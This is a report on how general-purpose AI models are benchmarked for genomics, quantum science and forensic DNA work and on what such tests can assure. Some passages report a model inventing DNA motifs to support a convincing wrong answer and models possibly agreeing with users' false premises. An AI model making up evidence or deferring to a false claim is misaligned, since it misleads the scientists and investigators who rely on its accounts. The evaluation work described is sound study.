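# General-purpose AI models in specialised science and public-safety work: how they are tested and what the tests can assure

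## What is being tested, and what assurance means

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, now do specialist work in genomics, quantum science and other technical fields. Police forces, regulators and emergency services have begun to use them too. Researchers test how well the models do this work with question sets, laboratory trials, expert audits and other methods. A public body that wants to use a model then has to decide how much it can rely on the results for its own purposes.

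Suppose a researcher gives a model the DNA sequences of several hundred patients and asks which genetic differences are more common in people with a certain disease. The model writes the analysis code, runs it and returns a ranked list. Suppose also that a crime laboratory analyst has a door-handle swab containing three people's DNA and asks the same model to help work out whether a suspect is one of them. In both jobs, the main task is to find a pattern in noisy genetic data and judge how strong it is.

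If the researcher's list is wrong, the project may lose months on a false lead, but a failed follow-up experiment will often expose the mistake. The crime laboratory has no such check, because nobody knows for certain who touched the door handle, and a wrong answer may help to convict an innocent person or free a guilty one. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that different laboratories can reach widely different results from the same mixed sample, although they agree when the sample is good and comes from one person.

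Each setting also demands different proof. *When algorithms testify* (Primorac, Primorac and Bozhinovski, 2026) lists what a judge considers under the Daubert standard, one of two US tests for scientific evidence: whether the method can be tested, has passed peer review, has a known error rate, has clear operating standards and is accepted in its field. A researcher does not need to establish any of these to decide which lead to follow up next.

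Crime laboratories already use specialised software, called probabilistic genotyping programs, to interpret mixed DNA samples. These programs try out combinations of contributors and produce a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observed DNA profile is if the suspect contributed than if someone else did. More than 100 state and federal laboratories in the US have adopted such programs, according to Primorac and colleagues. An analyst would most likely use a general-purpose model alongside one of these programs, for help with choosing assumptions, reading the output and drafting the report. The likelihood ratio depends on the analyst's assumptions, and Butler and colleagues stress that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. A model that influenced those assumptions would therefore change the result, even if it played no part in the calculation.

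### Models, agents and harnesses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many kinds of task. It distinguishes models from the systems people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

Specialised scientific models can rest on mathematics similar to that of general-purpose models. Language models of all kinds predict the next unit in a sequence. *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* explains that in genetics these units are often the letters of DNA or the building blocks of proteins, rather than words or parts of words. The distinction between specialised and general-purpose models is partly a convention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts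 Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many problems. They are specialised if classified by training data, and neither can read a laboratory's protocol or draft a statement for a court. A good result from one of them is weak evidence of how well a chatbot answers questions on the same subject.

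An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as code, files or instruments. In the researcher's case, it would split the biological question into smaller jobs, check the data quality, choose and run a statistical program, look at the intermediate results and repair code that fails. Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, contrast this with older workflow software, which follows steps that a person fixed in advance and can therefore run an unsuitable analysis without error. An agent chooses the steps itself, so its choices need testing too. It may group the samples wrongly or correct for the wrong thing, and the code will still finish without an error message. Pham and Hy therefore want evaluators to judge the whole process from question to conclusion as well as the final answer.

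A model's harness is the software around it, which supplies tools and instructions and limits what the model can do. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a similar definition and distinguishes the harness from the environment, the task world in which the agent acts. Usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* was partly prompted by a complaint that speakers at a 2026 machine-learning conference could not agree on what "harness" and "scaffold" meant. The AI developer Anthropic uses "agent harness" for the software that lets a model act and "evaluation harness" for the software that runs and scores a test.

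Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score for an agent is a score for a model and a harness together. A laboratory that connects a well-tested model to its own files and adds its own instructions has therefore built a system that nobody has tested yet.

### The genomics and quantum science in brief

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. A genome sequence is the order of those letters in an organism's DNA. One human set has about three billion letters. Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments, with some errors, and software then fits the fragments to a standard reference sequence. A genetic variant is a place where a person's sequence differs from the reference, sometimes by a single letter. Everyone carries millions of variants, and most have no known effect, so a large part of medical genomics is working out which ones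 matter.

Forensic DNA profiling usually examines a small set of locations where a short stretch of DNA repeats and the number of repeats varies between people. Each version is called an allele, and a person normally inherits one from each parent at each location, so a sample with more than two alleles at several locations probably contains more than one person's DNA. Butler and colleagues compare such a mixture to overlapping fingerprints, where it is hard to tell which ridge belongs to which print. Current methods can produce a profile from a few skin cells, but copying so little DNA introduces random variation, and some of the DNA may be unrelated to the crime.

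A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Engineers build qubits from tiny superconducting circuits, single charged atoms and other physical systems, and control many of them with precisely timed microwave or laser pulses.

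No two qubits are quite alike, so the right frequency, strength and length of a pulse differ from one to the next. These values also drift as conditions change. Calibration means measuring how each qubit responds and resetting its pulses to match. Without it, every operation goes slightly wrong and the errors build up over a calculation. The work suits agents because it is repetitive and leaves a clear record, and a mistake mostly wastes machine time. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) mentions one agent framework that already plans, runs and analyses quantum-computing experiments.

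### How a test produces a number

One invented example can illustrate most testing terms. A model has to classify 200 genetic variants as harmful, harmless or uncertain.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them | The 200 variants, with one point for each correct class |
| Reference answer | The answer that the benchmark treats as correct | "Harmful" for variant 17, because a panel of geneticists agreed on it |
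| Rubric | A list of criteria, written by experts, for marking an open-ended answer | For a written report on a variant: one point for citing the right evidence, one for stating the uncertainty |
| Pass rate | The share of attempts or tasks that meet the standard for success | 150 of 200 correct, or 75% |
| Expert baseline | The score that human specialists reach on the same tasks | Clinical geneticists get 180 of 200, or 90% |
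| Transfer | The extent to which performance on one set of tasks holds on another | Whether the 75% holds for a hospital whose patients have different ancestries |

Some reference answers are more certain than others. One sample question in Minami and colleagues' set asks which joint results a certain measurement of three linked qubits can give. Only four of the eight combinations are possible, and anyone who does the algebra correctly will find the same four. The classification of a genetic variant, by contrast, rests on expert judgement, and experts revise it as evidence comes in. A likelihood ratio calculated from a crime-scene DNA mixture has no true value to be compared with. Laboratories can mix the DNA of known people and check whether a method identifies the right ones, but this is slightly different from checking whether the ratio itself is correct.

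Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is good if two specialists, working separately, would agree on whether an answer passes. Scoring can still go wrong. In a simulated flight-booking task, the company's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the benchmark recorded a failure.

### Capability, reliability, safety and assurance

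A pass rate is mainly evidence of capability, meaning whether a model can do a task. Reliability is how often it does so, and models with the same pass rate can differ greatly in this. For example, model A might class 150 of the 200 variants correctly every time and the other 50 wrongly every time, while model B has a 75% chance of being right on each variant at each attempt. Both would score about 75%, but B has only a 42% chance (0.75³) of getting a given variant right three times in a row. A laboratory could try to learn which kinds of variant A gets wrong and give those to a person, but this wouldn't work for B, because its errors could fall on any variant.

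In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a score that measures this difference. They run each task several times, take its success rate p, calculate (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Model A would score 1 and model B 0.25. They also measure robustness (whether performance holds up when a request is reworded or a tool fails) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

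In forensic science, reliability means more than consistency. Butler and colleagues call a method highly reliable if it consistently produces accurate results, and they treat reliability as a matter of degree. Model A is unreliable by this definition because it consistently failed on 50 variants.

Safety concerns what happens when the system fails. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks a set rule, such as a ban on deleting data, and weight each breach by severity: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the breach rate and the average severity. They keep it out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score can also hide one. An agent with one high-severity breach in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with four low-severity breaches, though the difference would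 matter greatly to a crime laboratory.

Assurance is justified confidence, open to checking by others, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike capability, reliability and safety, which are properties of the system, assurance also depends on the evidence and on who can see it. When Butler and colleagues at NIST asked for data on how well laboratories interpret mixtures, several laboratories replied that accreditors had already reviewed their studies, and invited the team to look at them privately. The team declined, arguing that a private review would only replace trust in the laboratories with trust in the team, and that nobody else could check the conclusion.

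The "stated use" matters just as much. Butler and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply a general statement about the reliability of DNA mixture methods to a particular case, because too many variables affect the result. Assessing reliability in a case requires data from known samples of similar complexity. Existing proficiency tests for analysts consist mainly of single-person samples and simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA, while casework often involves more contributors and much less DNA. This problem of transferring test results to casework predates any use of general-purpose models in crime laboratories.

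Pham and Hy grade the evidence for each evaluated use of a research agent in five stages: an illustrative output, a demonstrated run, a computation that others can replay, a computation that has passed suitable scientific checks, and a new real-world test of the agent's own result. Most of the 109 systems they mapped reached the fourth stage for the evaluated use, and only seven reached the fifth. Even the fifth stage covers only a single claim. For example, an experiment confirming that a designed protein fragment has the predicted shape doesn't show whether it works as a drug.

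Test results cannot settle how safe a system must be, because that is a decision about how much risk to accept. In some industries the operator has to set out the whole argument that a system is safe enough in a safety case, a document that links the evidence to a stated use in stated conditions.

### Harm from error and harm from misuse

A model can do harm by getting safety-relevant work wrong. *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* includes a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, mistook scrapes on a dead person's thighs, knees and elbow for scald burns and attributed them to long immersion in hot water. Tissue examination had ruled out burns. An investigator who believed the model would have investigated a scalding that never happened, and people tend to over-trust automated answers.

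A model can also do harm when it works correctly, if the person using it intends harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts, who warn that better AI performance in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats misuse and malfunction as separate categories of risk. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, a summary for security professionals, describes misuse as the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or for criminal purposes.

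As models improve, the risk of mistakes falls but the risk of misuse rises. A higher score on an expert biology benchmark suggests that a model will make fewer mistakes in a hospital or laboratory, but also that it could give more capable help to someone with bad intentions. Developers respond to the risk of misuse with safeguards: refusals, filters and rules about who gets access. These can also hinder legitimate users, since a filter that blocks questions about poisons may block a forensic toxicologist.

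Test reports are easy to misread because "safety" can refer to either the risk that a model complies with harmful requests or the risk that it does damage when it fails at legitimate work. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two and observe that safety tests of AI models have largely examined the first. Their own measures leave out deliberate attacks. A good result on a test of one risk does not measure the other.

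A crime laboratory has to consider both whether AI could be used to tamper with evidence and whether a model interprets evidence correctly. *Researchers used AI-assisted code to undetectably tamper with data from computerized scans* (Collins, 2026) reports that researchers altered the data files produced by widely used DNA-analysis machines without leaving a detectable trace. A model that later interpreted such a file could reason correctly and still identify the wrong person.

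## Question-and-answer tests in genomics and quantum science

The cheapest way to test a model on a specialist subject is to give it a large set of questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Several research groups have built such sets for genomics and quantum science. The newest models in their published results date from late 2025, and the main developers have all since released stronger ones, so the scores below probably understate what current models can do.

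### How the questions are made

Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, took their questions from public databases. For one kind of question, they picked 100 single-letter genetic variants at random and asked which chromosome each one is on. They did the same for 15 other kinds, making 1,600 questions in all. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, used a program to turn each recorded fact about a gene into a question, which produced more than 540,000 questions covering about 190,000 human genes. Where the database had no entry, the correct response was "no right answer".

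Minami and colleagues built QuantumBench from 769 problems in 15 university courses and textbooks, along with the instructors' solutions. They added seven wrong options to each problem, including the results of a dropped sign or a mistake partway through the calculation. For *Quantum-Audit*, Afane, Mao and colleagues (2026) had quantum computing researchers write 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Three language models drafted over 8,000 more from research papers, and experts helped cut these to another 1,000.

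Using a database makes it easy to produce test questions in bulk, but its entries can be missing or out of date, and a model loses marks for a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong.

Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses blindly among n options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/n. A score of 60% then corresponds to a k of 20% with two options, 47% with four and 54% with eight, the number used in QuantumBench. These figures are rough because a model can often rule out an option or two before guessing. Models may also select a particular letter more often than others, so Huang and colleagues repeat their multiple-choice questions with the correct option in different positions.

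Memorisation is not a problem for questions that are meant to test recall, such as which chromosome a gene is on. But a model that has seen the solution to a physics problem can answer it without working through the physics. Minami and colleagues reworded their problems and wrote new options to prevent this. They also translated the set into Japanese and got very similar scores, which they take as a sign that the models were not relying on memorised solutions. This is only moderate evidence, because a model may be able to apply a solution memorised in one language to a question in another. All these question sets are now online, so the risk is greater for later models, which may have trained on them.

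### Reading raw DNA

*GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six general-purpose models from 2025 could identify pieces of DNA between 6 and 1,000 letters long. Half of its 5,200 questions have two options and half have four. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Max.

The table gives the six models' average score on each task and, in brackets, how many beat chance by more than luck would explain. The last column gives the scores of DNABERT-2, a specialised DNA model that the team trained separately for each task.

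| Task | What the model has to recognise | Two options (chance: 50%) | Four options (chance: 25%) | DNABERT-2 (two / four options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancers and promoters | Two kinds of DNA switch that control when a gene is active | 65.2% (6 of 6) | 53.8% (6 of 6) | 91.2% / 82.8% |
| Splice sites | Places where the cell cuts and rejoins a gene's message | 50.8% (1 of 6) | 27.7% (2 of 6) | 71.8% / 52.8% |
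| Taxonomy | Whether the DNA comes from an animal, a bacterium or a virus | 64.4% (6 of 6) | 62.1% (6 of 6) | 99.2% / 98.4% |
| Histone marks | Chemical tags on the proteins that package this stretch of DNA | 53.5% (2 of 6) | 34.7% (6 of 6) | 65.6% / 48.2% |
| Binding sites | Which gene-regulating protein attaches somewhere in a 100-letter stretch | 55.4% (5 of 6) | 47.5% (6 of 6) | 60.6% / 66.6% |
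| Binding motifs | The same proteins' short target patterns, shown on their own | 69.8% (6 of 6) | 77.7% (6 of 6) | 67.0% / 54.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the six models, averaging 66.3% on two-option questions and 60.9% on four-option ones. It reached 92% on the four-option motif questions, the only task where the general-purpose models as a group beat DNABERT-2. This may be because textbooks and papers print many of these short patterns. Accuracy on splice sites was close to chance. For some of the splice-site questions, Long and colleagues made fake sites by shuffling DNA while keeping each pair of neighbouring letters as common as before, so a model cannot spot the fakes from the overall mix of letters.

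The mix of letters in a sequence helps considerably on the other tasks. Long and colleagues also trained a simple program that uses only the share of G and C in a sequence. It averaged 59.8% on the two-option questions, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and beat all six models at distinguishing enhancers from promoters. A second program, which counts three-letter combinations, averaged 69.5% and beat all six models overall. The comparison is a little unfair because these programs learned from thousands of labelled examples and the general-purpose models had none. Still, it shows that a program can score well above chance on these questions while doing little of what a geneticist would call reading the sequence.

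One experiment tested whether models could recognise a protein's binding site in a DNA sequence, both when the protein was named and when they had to infer it. The protein, CTCF, helps to fold DNA into loops. When four-option questions named CTCF and asked which sequence contained its binding site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each got 63.9% right. When the questions instead asked which sequence was associated with DNA loops, the models had to work out that this meant CTCF before looking for its site. Both models' scores fell to 27.1%, barely above chance, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 67.5% to 44.6%.

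The team also sorted 200 of Gemini 3 Pro's errors by type. In 47%, the model relied too much on a familiar pattern, and in 32%, on the mix of letters. In 13%, it lost track of the letters and made up evidence. For example, it classified an enhancer as a promoter, citing two six-letter motifs that were not in the sequence. A user who read only the explanation would have found it convincing.

The models were told to pick one option every time and not to hedge, so the results do not show whether a model would otherwise have answered that it couldn't tell. Each model also answered each question only once, so the results do not show how much scores vary between runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (Rithvik, 2026) found an average variation of 6.3 percentage points between runs on a set of 20 tasks, or about one task. The variation in an average over 5,200 questions should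 be much smaller.

### Knowing about genes

Researchers are more likely to ask a chatbot what a gene does than to paste in its sequence. Huang and colleagues tested 27 models on this kind of knowledge, using 2,710 questions sampled from their full set. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 61.9%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 59.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.0%.

MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 that Google trained for medicine, scored 41.3%, lower than the 47.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical papers and clinical notes contain few of the detailed gene facts needed to answer the questions.

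All the models did worse on little-studied genes. Few papers mention these genes, and many have only a provisional name, the letters LOC and a number, which gives a model nothing to infer from. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a model on a rare disease, because specialists are most likely to need help with obscure genes.

The "no right answer" questions test whether a model makes something up when there is nothing to find. Newer and larger models generally did better on them. Models were more likely to recognise that a gene had no recorded synonym than that it had no recorded chromosome location. An empty database field can also mean that nobody has filled it in yet, so some answers that Huang and colleagues count as invented could in principle be correct.

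Their marking of free-text answers has a similar weakness, because it measures how closely the wording matches a short reference summary. When they gave GPT-4o research abstracts about the gene SHOC2, it used them to add relevant detail, but its score for overlapping wording fell from 0.225 to 0.185.

Shang and colleagues avoided this by marking 48,000 answers by hand. They tested ten set-ups, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced, which newer models have long since replaced. Their overall score gives −1 for a completely wrong answer and 0 for an admission that the model cannot answer. A model that admits when it cannot answer can therefore score higher than one that gets slightly more questions right but answers the rest wrongly.

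The models often replied that they could not find where a piece of DNA belongs in the genome. They rarely gave such a reply when asked to turn a gene's catalogue number into its usual name, even though GPT-4o without web access got 99% of these wrong. With web access it got 99% right, but this access made almost no difference to its answers about single-letter variants, probably because few web pages discuss any given variant. To answer questions about variants or to locate DNA, a model needed a direct connection to the genome databases. SeqSnap, a version of GPT-4o that Shang and colleagues connected in this way, located 92% of the human DNA samples, while most of the unconnected models scored close to zero.

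*GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 1,600-question test on six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best model on its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 15.8% right. With a harness that supplied databases and analysis tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72.4%.

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only exact matches with the reference answer, so a correct answer with a few extra words failed. The harness included strict rules on how to phrase the answer, while the models on their own received only the question, so part of the gap comes from formatting. Tools clearly made a difference too, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded the answers for quality, also rated the harness versions much higher. Both graders were among the six models tested, but with the harness each rated at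 least one rival above itself. The median score with tools was only 8% on whether a gene codes for a protein, a yes-or-no question on which guessing would do far better. Abdelsalam and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous database entries and poor prompts. Whatever the cause, such a low score is poor evidence of what the models know.

### Quantum science

QuantumBench covers nine areas, from optics and quantum chemistry to string theory, and three-quarters of its questions are algebra. Minami and colleagues tested 27 models in 48 configurations, without web search or other tools. GPT-5 scored highest, and no model that answered without first reasoning step by step scored above 80%.

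The questions are at undergraduate level. The three physicists who rated them put none in the hardest category and none at doctoral level. Minami and colleagues could not find experts for every area, so they tested no people and have no expert baseline.

The models did poorly on some questions that the physicists rated easy. One asks whether two particular measurements of a rotating quantum system are together enough to identify its state, and the models averaged only 29% on it. One model answered no, citing two states that share the same value on the first measurement. But those states have different values on the second, so the two measurements together do tell them apart.

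Afane and colleagues tested 26 models on their 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 84.0% and GPT-5.2 Pro second with 83.8%. Both scored much higher on the model-drafted questions (about 90%) than on the expert-written ones (about 78%), and the other models showed a similar gap. Afane and colleagues suggest that the model-drafted questions may follow phrasings in the models' training data. The three models that drafted these questions, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were also among those tested. Scores on the expert-written half are a safer guide for buyers comparing products.

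Scores also fell as the topics became more recent. GPT-5.2 Pro got 93% on basic concepts, 82% on algorithms and 73% on the security of quantum computers, where much of the research is new. On a 500-question subset, research and agent modes, which let models search for information, raised scores by 6.7 points on average.

On quizzes like the one Afane and colleagues used, the best models of late 2025 seem to have been roughly level with experienced researchers. The paper reports that the best models beat human experts, but the people surveyed answered only 30 questions, while the models answered 2,000, half of them from the easier set. The experts' average is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 74.6% in one place and 79.4% in another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between the two, with 78.4% on the expert-written questions.

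### Questions with a false premise

Quantum-Audit also includes 350 questions that contain a false statement. In one, the false statement is that Shor's algorithm gives an exponential speed-up for all NP-complete problems, and the question is which optimisation technique works best in practice. Shor's algorithm would let a large quantum computer find the factors of a very big number far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. NP-complete problems are a broad family of hard problems that includes many in scheduling and route planning. Shor's algorithm is not a general method for solving them, so the question has no good answer.

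A model that only recommends a technique fails, even if the technique is sensible. To pass, it has to reject the premise and explain that Shor's algorithm applies to factoring and a related problem, the discrete logarithm. The false claim is easy to miss because it appears as background in an opening clause, and the user seems to want help with something else.

Nine leading models answered these questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 65.7%, so it failed to correct about 120 of the 350 false statements. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 64.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest with 56.3%. The same models did better on 350 open-ended questions without a false premise, where GPT-5.2 Pro scored 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.7%.

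A model may fail such a question because it cannot tell that the statement is false, or because it can tell but agrees with the user anyway. The scores do not distinguish between these causes; doing so would require asking for the same facts directly as well. The set also has no matching questions with true premises, so a model that objected to every premise would score 100%. A public body using this kind of test should mix true and false premises.

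Testing whether models catch false assumptions in questions would be worth the trouble, because people under pressure often put their assumptions into what they ask. A crime laboratory analyst might write "given that this sample has two contributors" when the data point to three. If the model accepts that, all its later conclusions about the suspect will rest on a mistake it could have caught.

### What the question leaves out

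Writers of good question sets remove anything unclear. Long and colleagues excluded DNA sequences with unreadable letters. Minami and colleagues kept only problems with a single definite solution and added any missing definitions. This makes the marking fair, but it also leaves out much of a specialist's work, where the data may be bad and nobody has said exactly what to calculate.

A high score can therefore be good evidence that a model can recall the facts of a field, find signals in a short piece of DNA or object to a false statement. It is much weaker evidence that the model would choose the right statistical method, detect that someone had swapped two samples or complete a long task. The shuffled splice sites in GenomeQA come closest to testing whether a model can detect bad data, and in at least one case Gemini 3 Pro identified a shuffled sequence as a real site and explained at some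 length why it had to be real. To test these other abilities, testers have to give the model the data and let it make the decisions, as in GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of complete genomic analyses.

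## Tests of complete genomic analyses

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GeneBench-Pro in June 2026. It has 129 problems, most of them in genetics, including two on forensic DNA.

Each problem in *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) gives an agent a short prompt, messy data files and a precisely defined quantity to estimate. The agent works in a closed computing environment with standard statistics and genetics software and no internet access. It returns one or more values, which a program compares with the reference answer, and the whole attempt fails if any value is wrong.

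The problems are difficult because they require decisions that the prompt doesn't mention. Li and Ho count between 3 and 13 points in each problem, with a median of 6, where a plausible wrong choice would change the final answer. A mistake at an early point invalidates everything after it.

One of the ten public problems in OpenAI's *Innerhalb von Genebench-Pro* (2026) is to estimate how strongly natural selection favoured a gene variant in an ancient population. According to the prompt, the sequencing machine's error rate is about 1%, and the error column in the data is the average of two rates, one for each direction of misreading. But the first rows of that column show 16%, probably because old DNA decays, which makes one letter look like another, mostly in one direction. The two rates would then be roughly 1% and 31%. An analyst who applied 16% in both directions would miscalculate how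 common the variant was in every sample.

### Why the data are simulated

Two competent analysts working with real data often make different choices and get different answers. Suppose an analysis has six steps, and at each one an agent has a 10% chance of making a sound choice that the test's designers didn't foresee. Only 53% of sound analyses (0.9⁶) would then match the reference answer. The benchmark would look hard, but it would wrongly fail the other 47%. Li and Ho argue that many benchmarks built on old research data have this flaw.

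They avoid it by writing a program that generates the data, including its faults. They then run the correct analysis on the data to get the reference answer, which can differ slightly from the value set in the program. Similarly, a fair coin may land heads 53 times in 100, and anyone who has only those 100 throws should estimate the chance of heads at 53%. They also run plausible wrong analyses to check that these give clearly different answers, and vary the cutoffs to check that other reasonable choices still give the reference answer.

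Simulation doesn't protect against mistakes in the reference analysis. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and two had such serious flaws that Li and Ho dropped them. In a third, the reference code did not apply the standard method for measuring genetic correlation that it was supposed to use. In a fourth, a faulty formula made simulated children too unlike their parents. Li and Ho corrected both, but 47 of the 129 problems have had no outside review.

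The approach also makes the problems less realistic. Li and Ho acknowledge that their files are smaller and better documented than those of real studies, and lack their peculiar irregularities. Every problem also has an answer that can be found from the files. Real data sometimes can't answer the question, and a good analyst says so, but the benchmark can't reward a model for doing this because the prompt requires a value for every field. A high score on GeneBench-Pro therefore doesn't show whether a model can recognise a sample that is too poor to interpret, which a crime laboratory would want to know.

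### A carrier-screening problem

One public problem concerns a disorder linked to an invented gene, DRX1. A child develops the disorder only if both parents pass on a faulty copy of the gene. People with one faulty copy are healthy carriers, and the screening test for carriers misses some of them. The agent has to estimate a couple's chance of conceiving an affected child when one of them, of African ancestry, has tested negative and the other comes from a list of potential partners.

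The model receives five tables: the screened adults, the potential partners, control samples with known carrier status, a description of what the test looks for, and the raw test readings.

The agent first has to work out who is a carrier. Some people are missing part of the gene, but a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere in the genome can produce a reading that looks like this deletion, and the agent must exclude those false readings. It must also count two of the test's markers as one fault when they sit on the same copy of the chromosome, and separately when they sit on opposite copies.

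Next, the agent uses the control samples to measure how often the test misses each kind of fault. The test detects the deletion less often in people of African ancestry, so an average over all the controls gives the wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a group are carriers, half with a fault the test finds 98% of the time and half with a deletion it finds only 50% of the time. The test misses 0.1% + 2.5% = 2.6% of the group. The other 90% are not carriers and all test negative if there are no false alarms. The chance that someone with a negative result is a carrier is therefore 2.6/(2.6 + 90), or 2.8%. An analyst who used an average detection rate of 90% would get 1/(1 + 90), or 1.1%, and would tell couples that their risk was less than half its true value.

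Finally, the agent must estimate the share of carriers among potential partners. Only some have been tested, and those aren't typical of the full list, so the agent has to adjust for the difference. The couple's risk is the first person's remaining chance of being a carrier, times the partner's chance, times ¼, the chance that a child of two carriers inherits both faulty copies.

In the reference answer, the first person's remaining chance of being a carrier is 0.0396 and the couple's risk is 0.00277, or about 1 in 360. These figures imply that about 28% of potential partners are carriers. The agent must also report that percentage and the carrier rates in two ancestry groups, and all five numbers must be correct.

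### What the models scored

Li and Ho ran most models ten times on each problem, but ran Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's "Pro" versions five times. The table shows selected results, each at the model's best setting.

| Model | Average pass rate | Problems never solved | Problems solved in at least half of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 55.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 45.7% | 30.2% |
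| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 67.4% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 64.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 70.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 77.5% | 1.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.6% | 77.5% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved 59 of the problems and solved 39 at least half the time, so its failures were far from random. The "never solved" column makes the models with only five attempts look worse, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, but ten times in a row only 35%.

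The margins of error are fairly wide. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 22.5% to 35.1%, so the difference between it and its Pro version could be due to chance. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.8, whose interval ends at 21.2%, is probably not due to chance.

How much a model reasoned before answering greatly affected its score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7% with reasoning switched off, 14.4% at the low setting and 28.7% at the maximum. A laboratory that runs the model at a lower reasoning setting than the testers used is likely to get worse results.

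Scores also depend on which problems a tester uses. OpenAI has given 50 of the harder ones to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In Li and Ho's own runs on those 50 problems, the pass rate was only 16.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a benchmark on which its own model comes first. Its *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) also describes a possible bias against its own models. OpenAI used GPT models to find easy problems and make them harder, which could have made the set harder for those models than for rivals. Independent runs on the 50 withheld problems are the best check for bias, since outsiders can't inspect most of the rest.

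Nobody has measured how many specialists would solve these problems correctly, so a pass rate of 28.7% can't be described as above or below human level. The reviewers did estimate that a typical problem would take a specialist 20 to 40 hours, and one of them, the geneticist Alexander Strudwick Young, thought the problems he saw would challenge a graduate student without regular help from a supervisor.

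These scores are also going out of date. When OpenAI began work on the original GeneBench, its best model, GPT-5, scored below 5%. In June 2026 the company expected that models might reach the maximum score on the new version, GeneBench-Pro, by the end of the year. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Current models probably do better on GeneBench-Pro than any in the table.

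### Noticing a fault and acting on it

Li and Ho also read the models' accounts of their reasoning to find out why GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed GPT-5.5. In the runs they compared, both models usually noticed that something was wrong with the data, but GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to change its analysis as a result.

In one problem, the agent has to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein. The instrument measures six fragments of the protein, and an analyst would normally average them. However, the variant can change the reading for a particular fragment even if the amount of protein stays the same. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both removed four bad calibration runs and corrected for differences between batches. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the variant's effect on each fragment's reading, found two that differed from the rest and averaged the other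 four.

Another problem is to estimate how well a drug works when patients start taking it at different times. A biomarker that changes during the disease influences who gets the drug and predicts how patients will do. GPT-5.5 accounted for the start dates but used a standard survival model, which can't separate the drug's effect from the biomarker's in this situation. GPT-5.6 Sol left out 818 patients who were already on the drug and weighted the others by how likely they were to start it, which is a recognised way to handle this difficulty.

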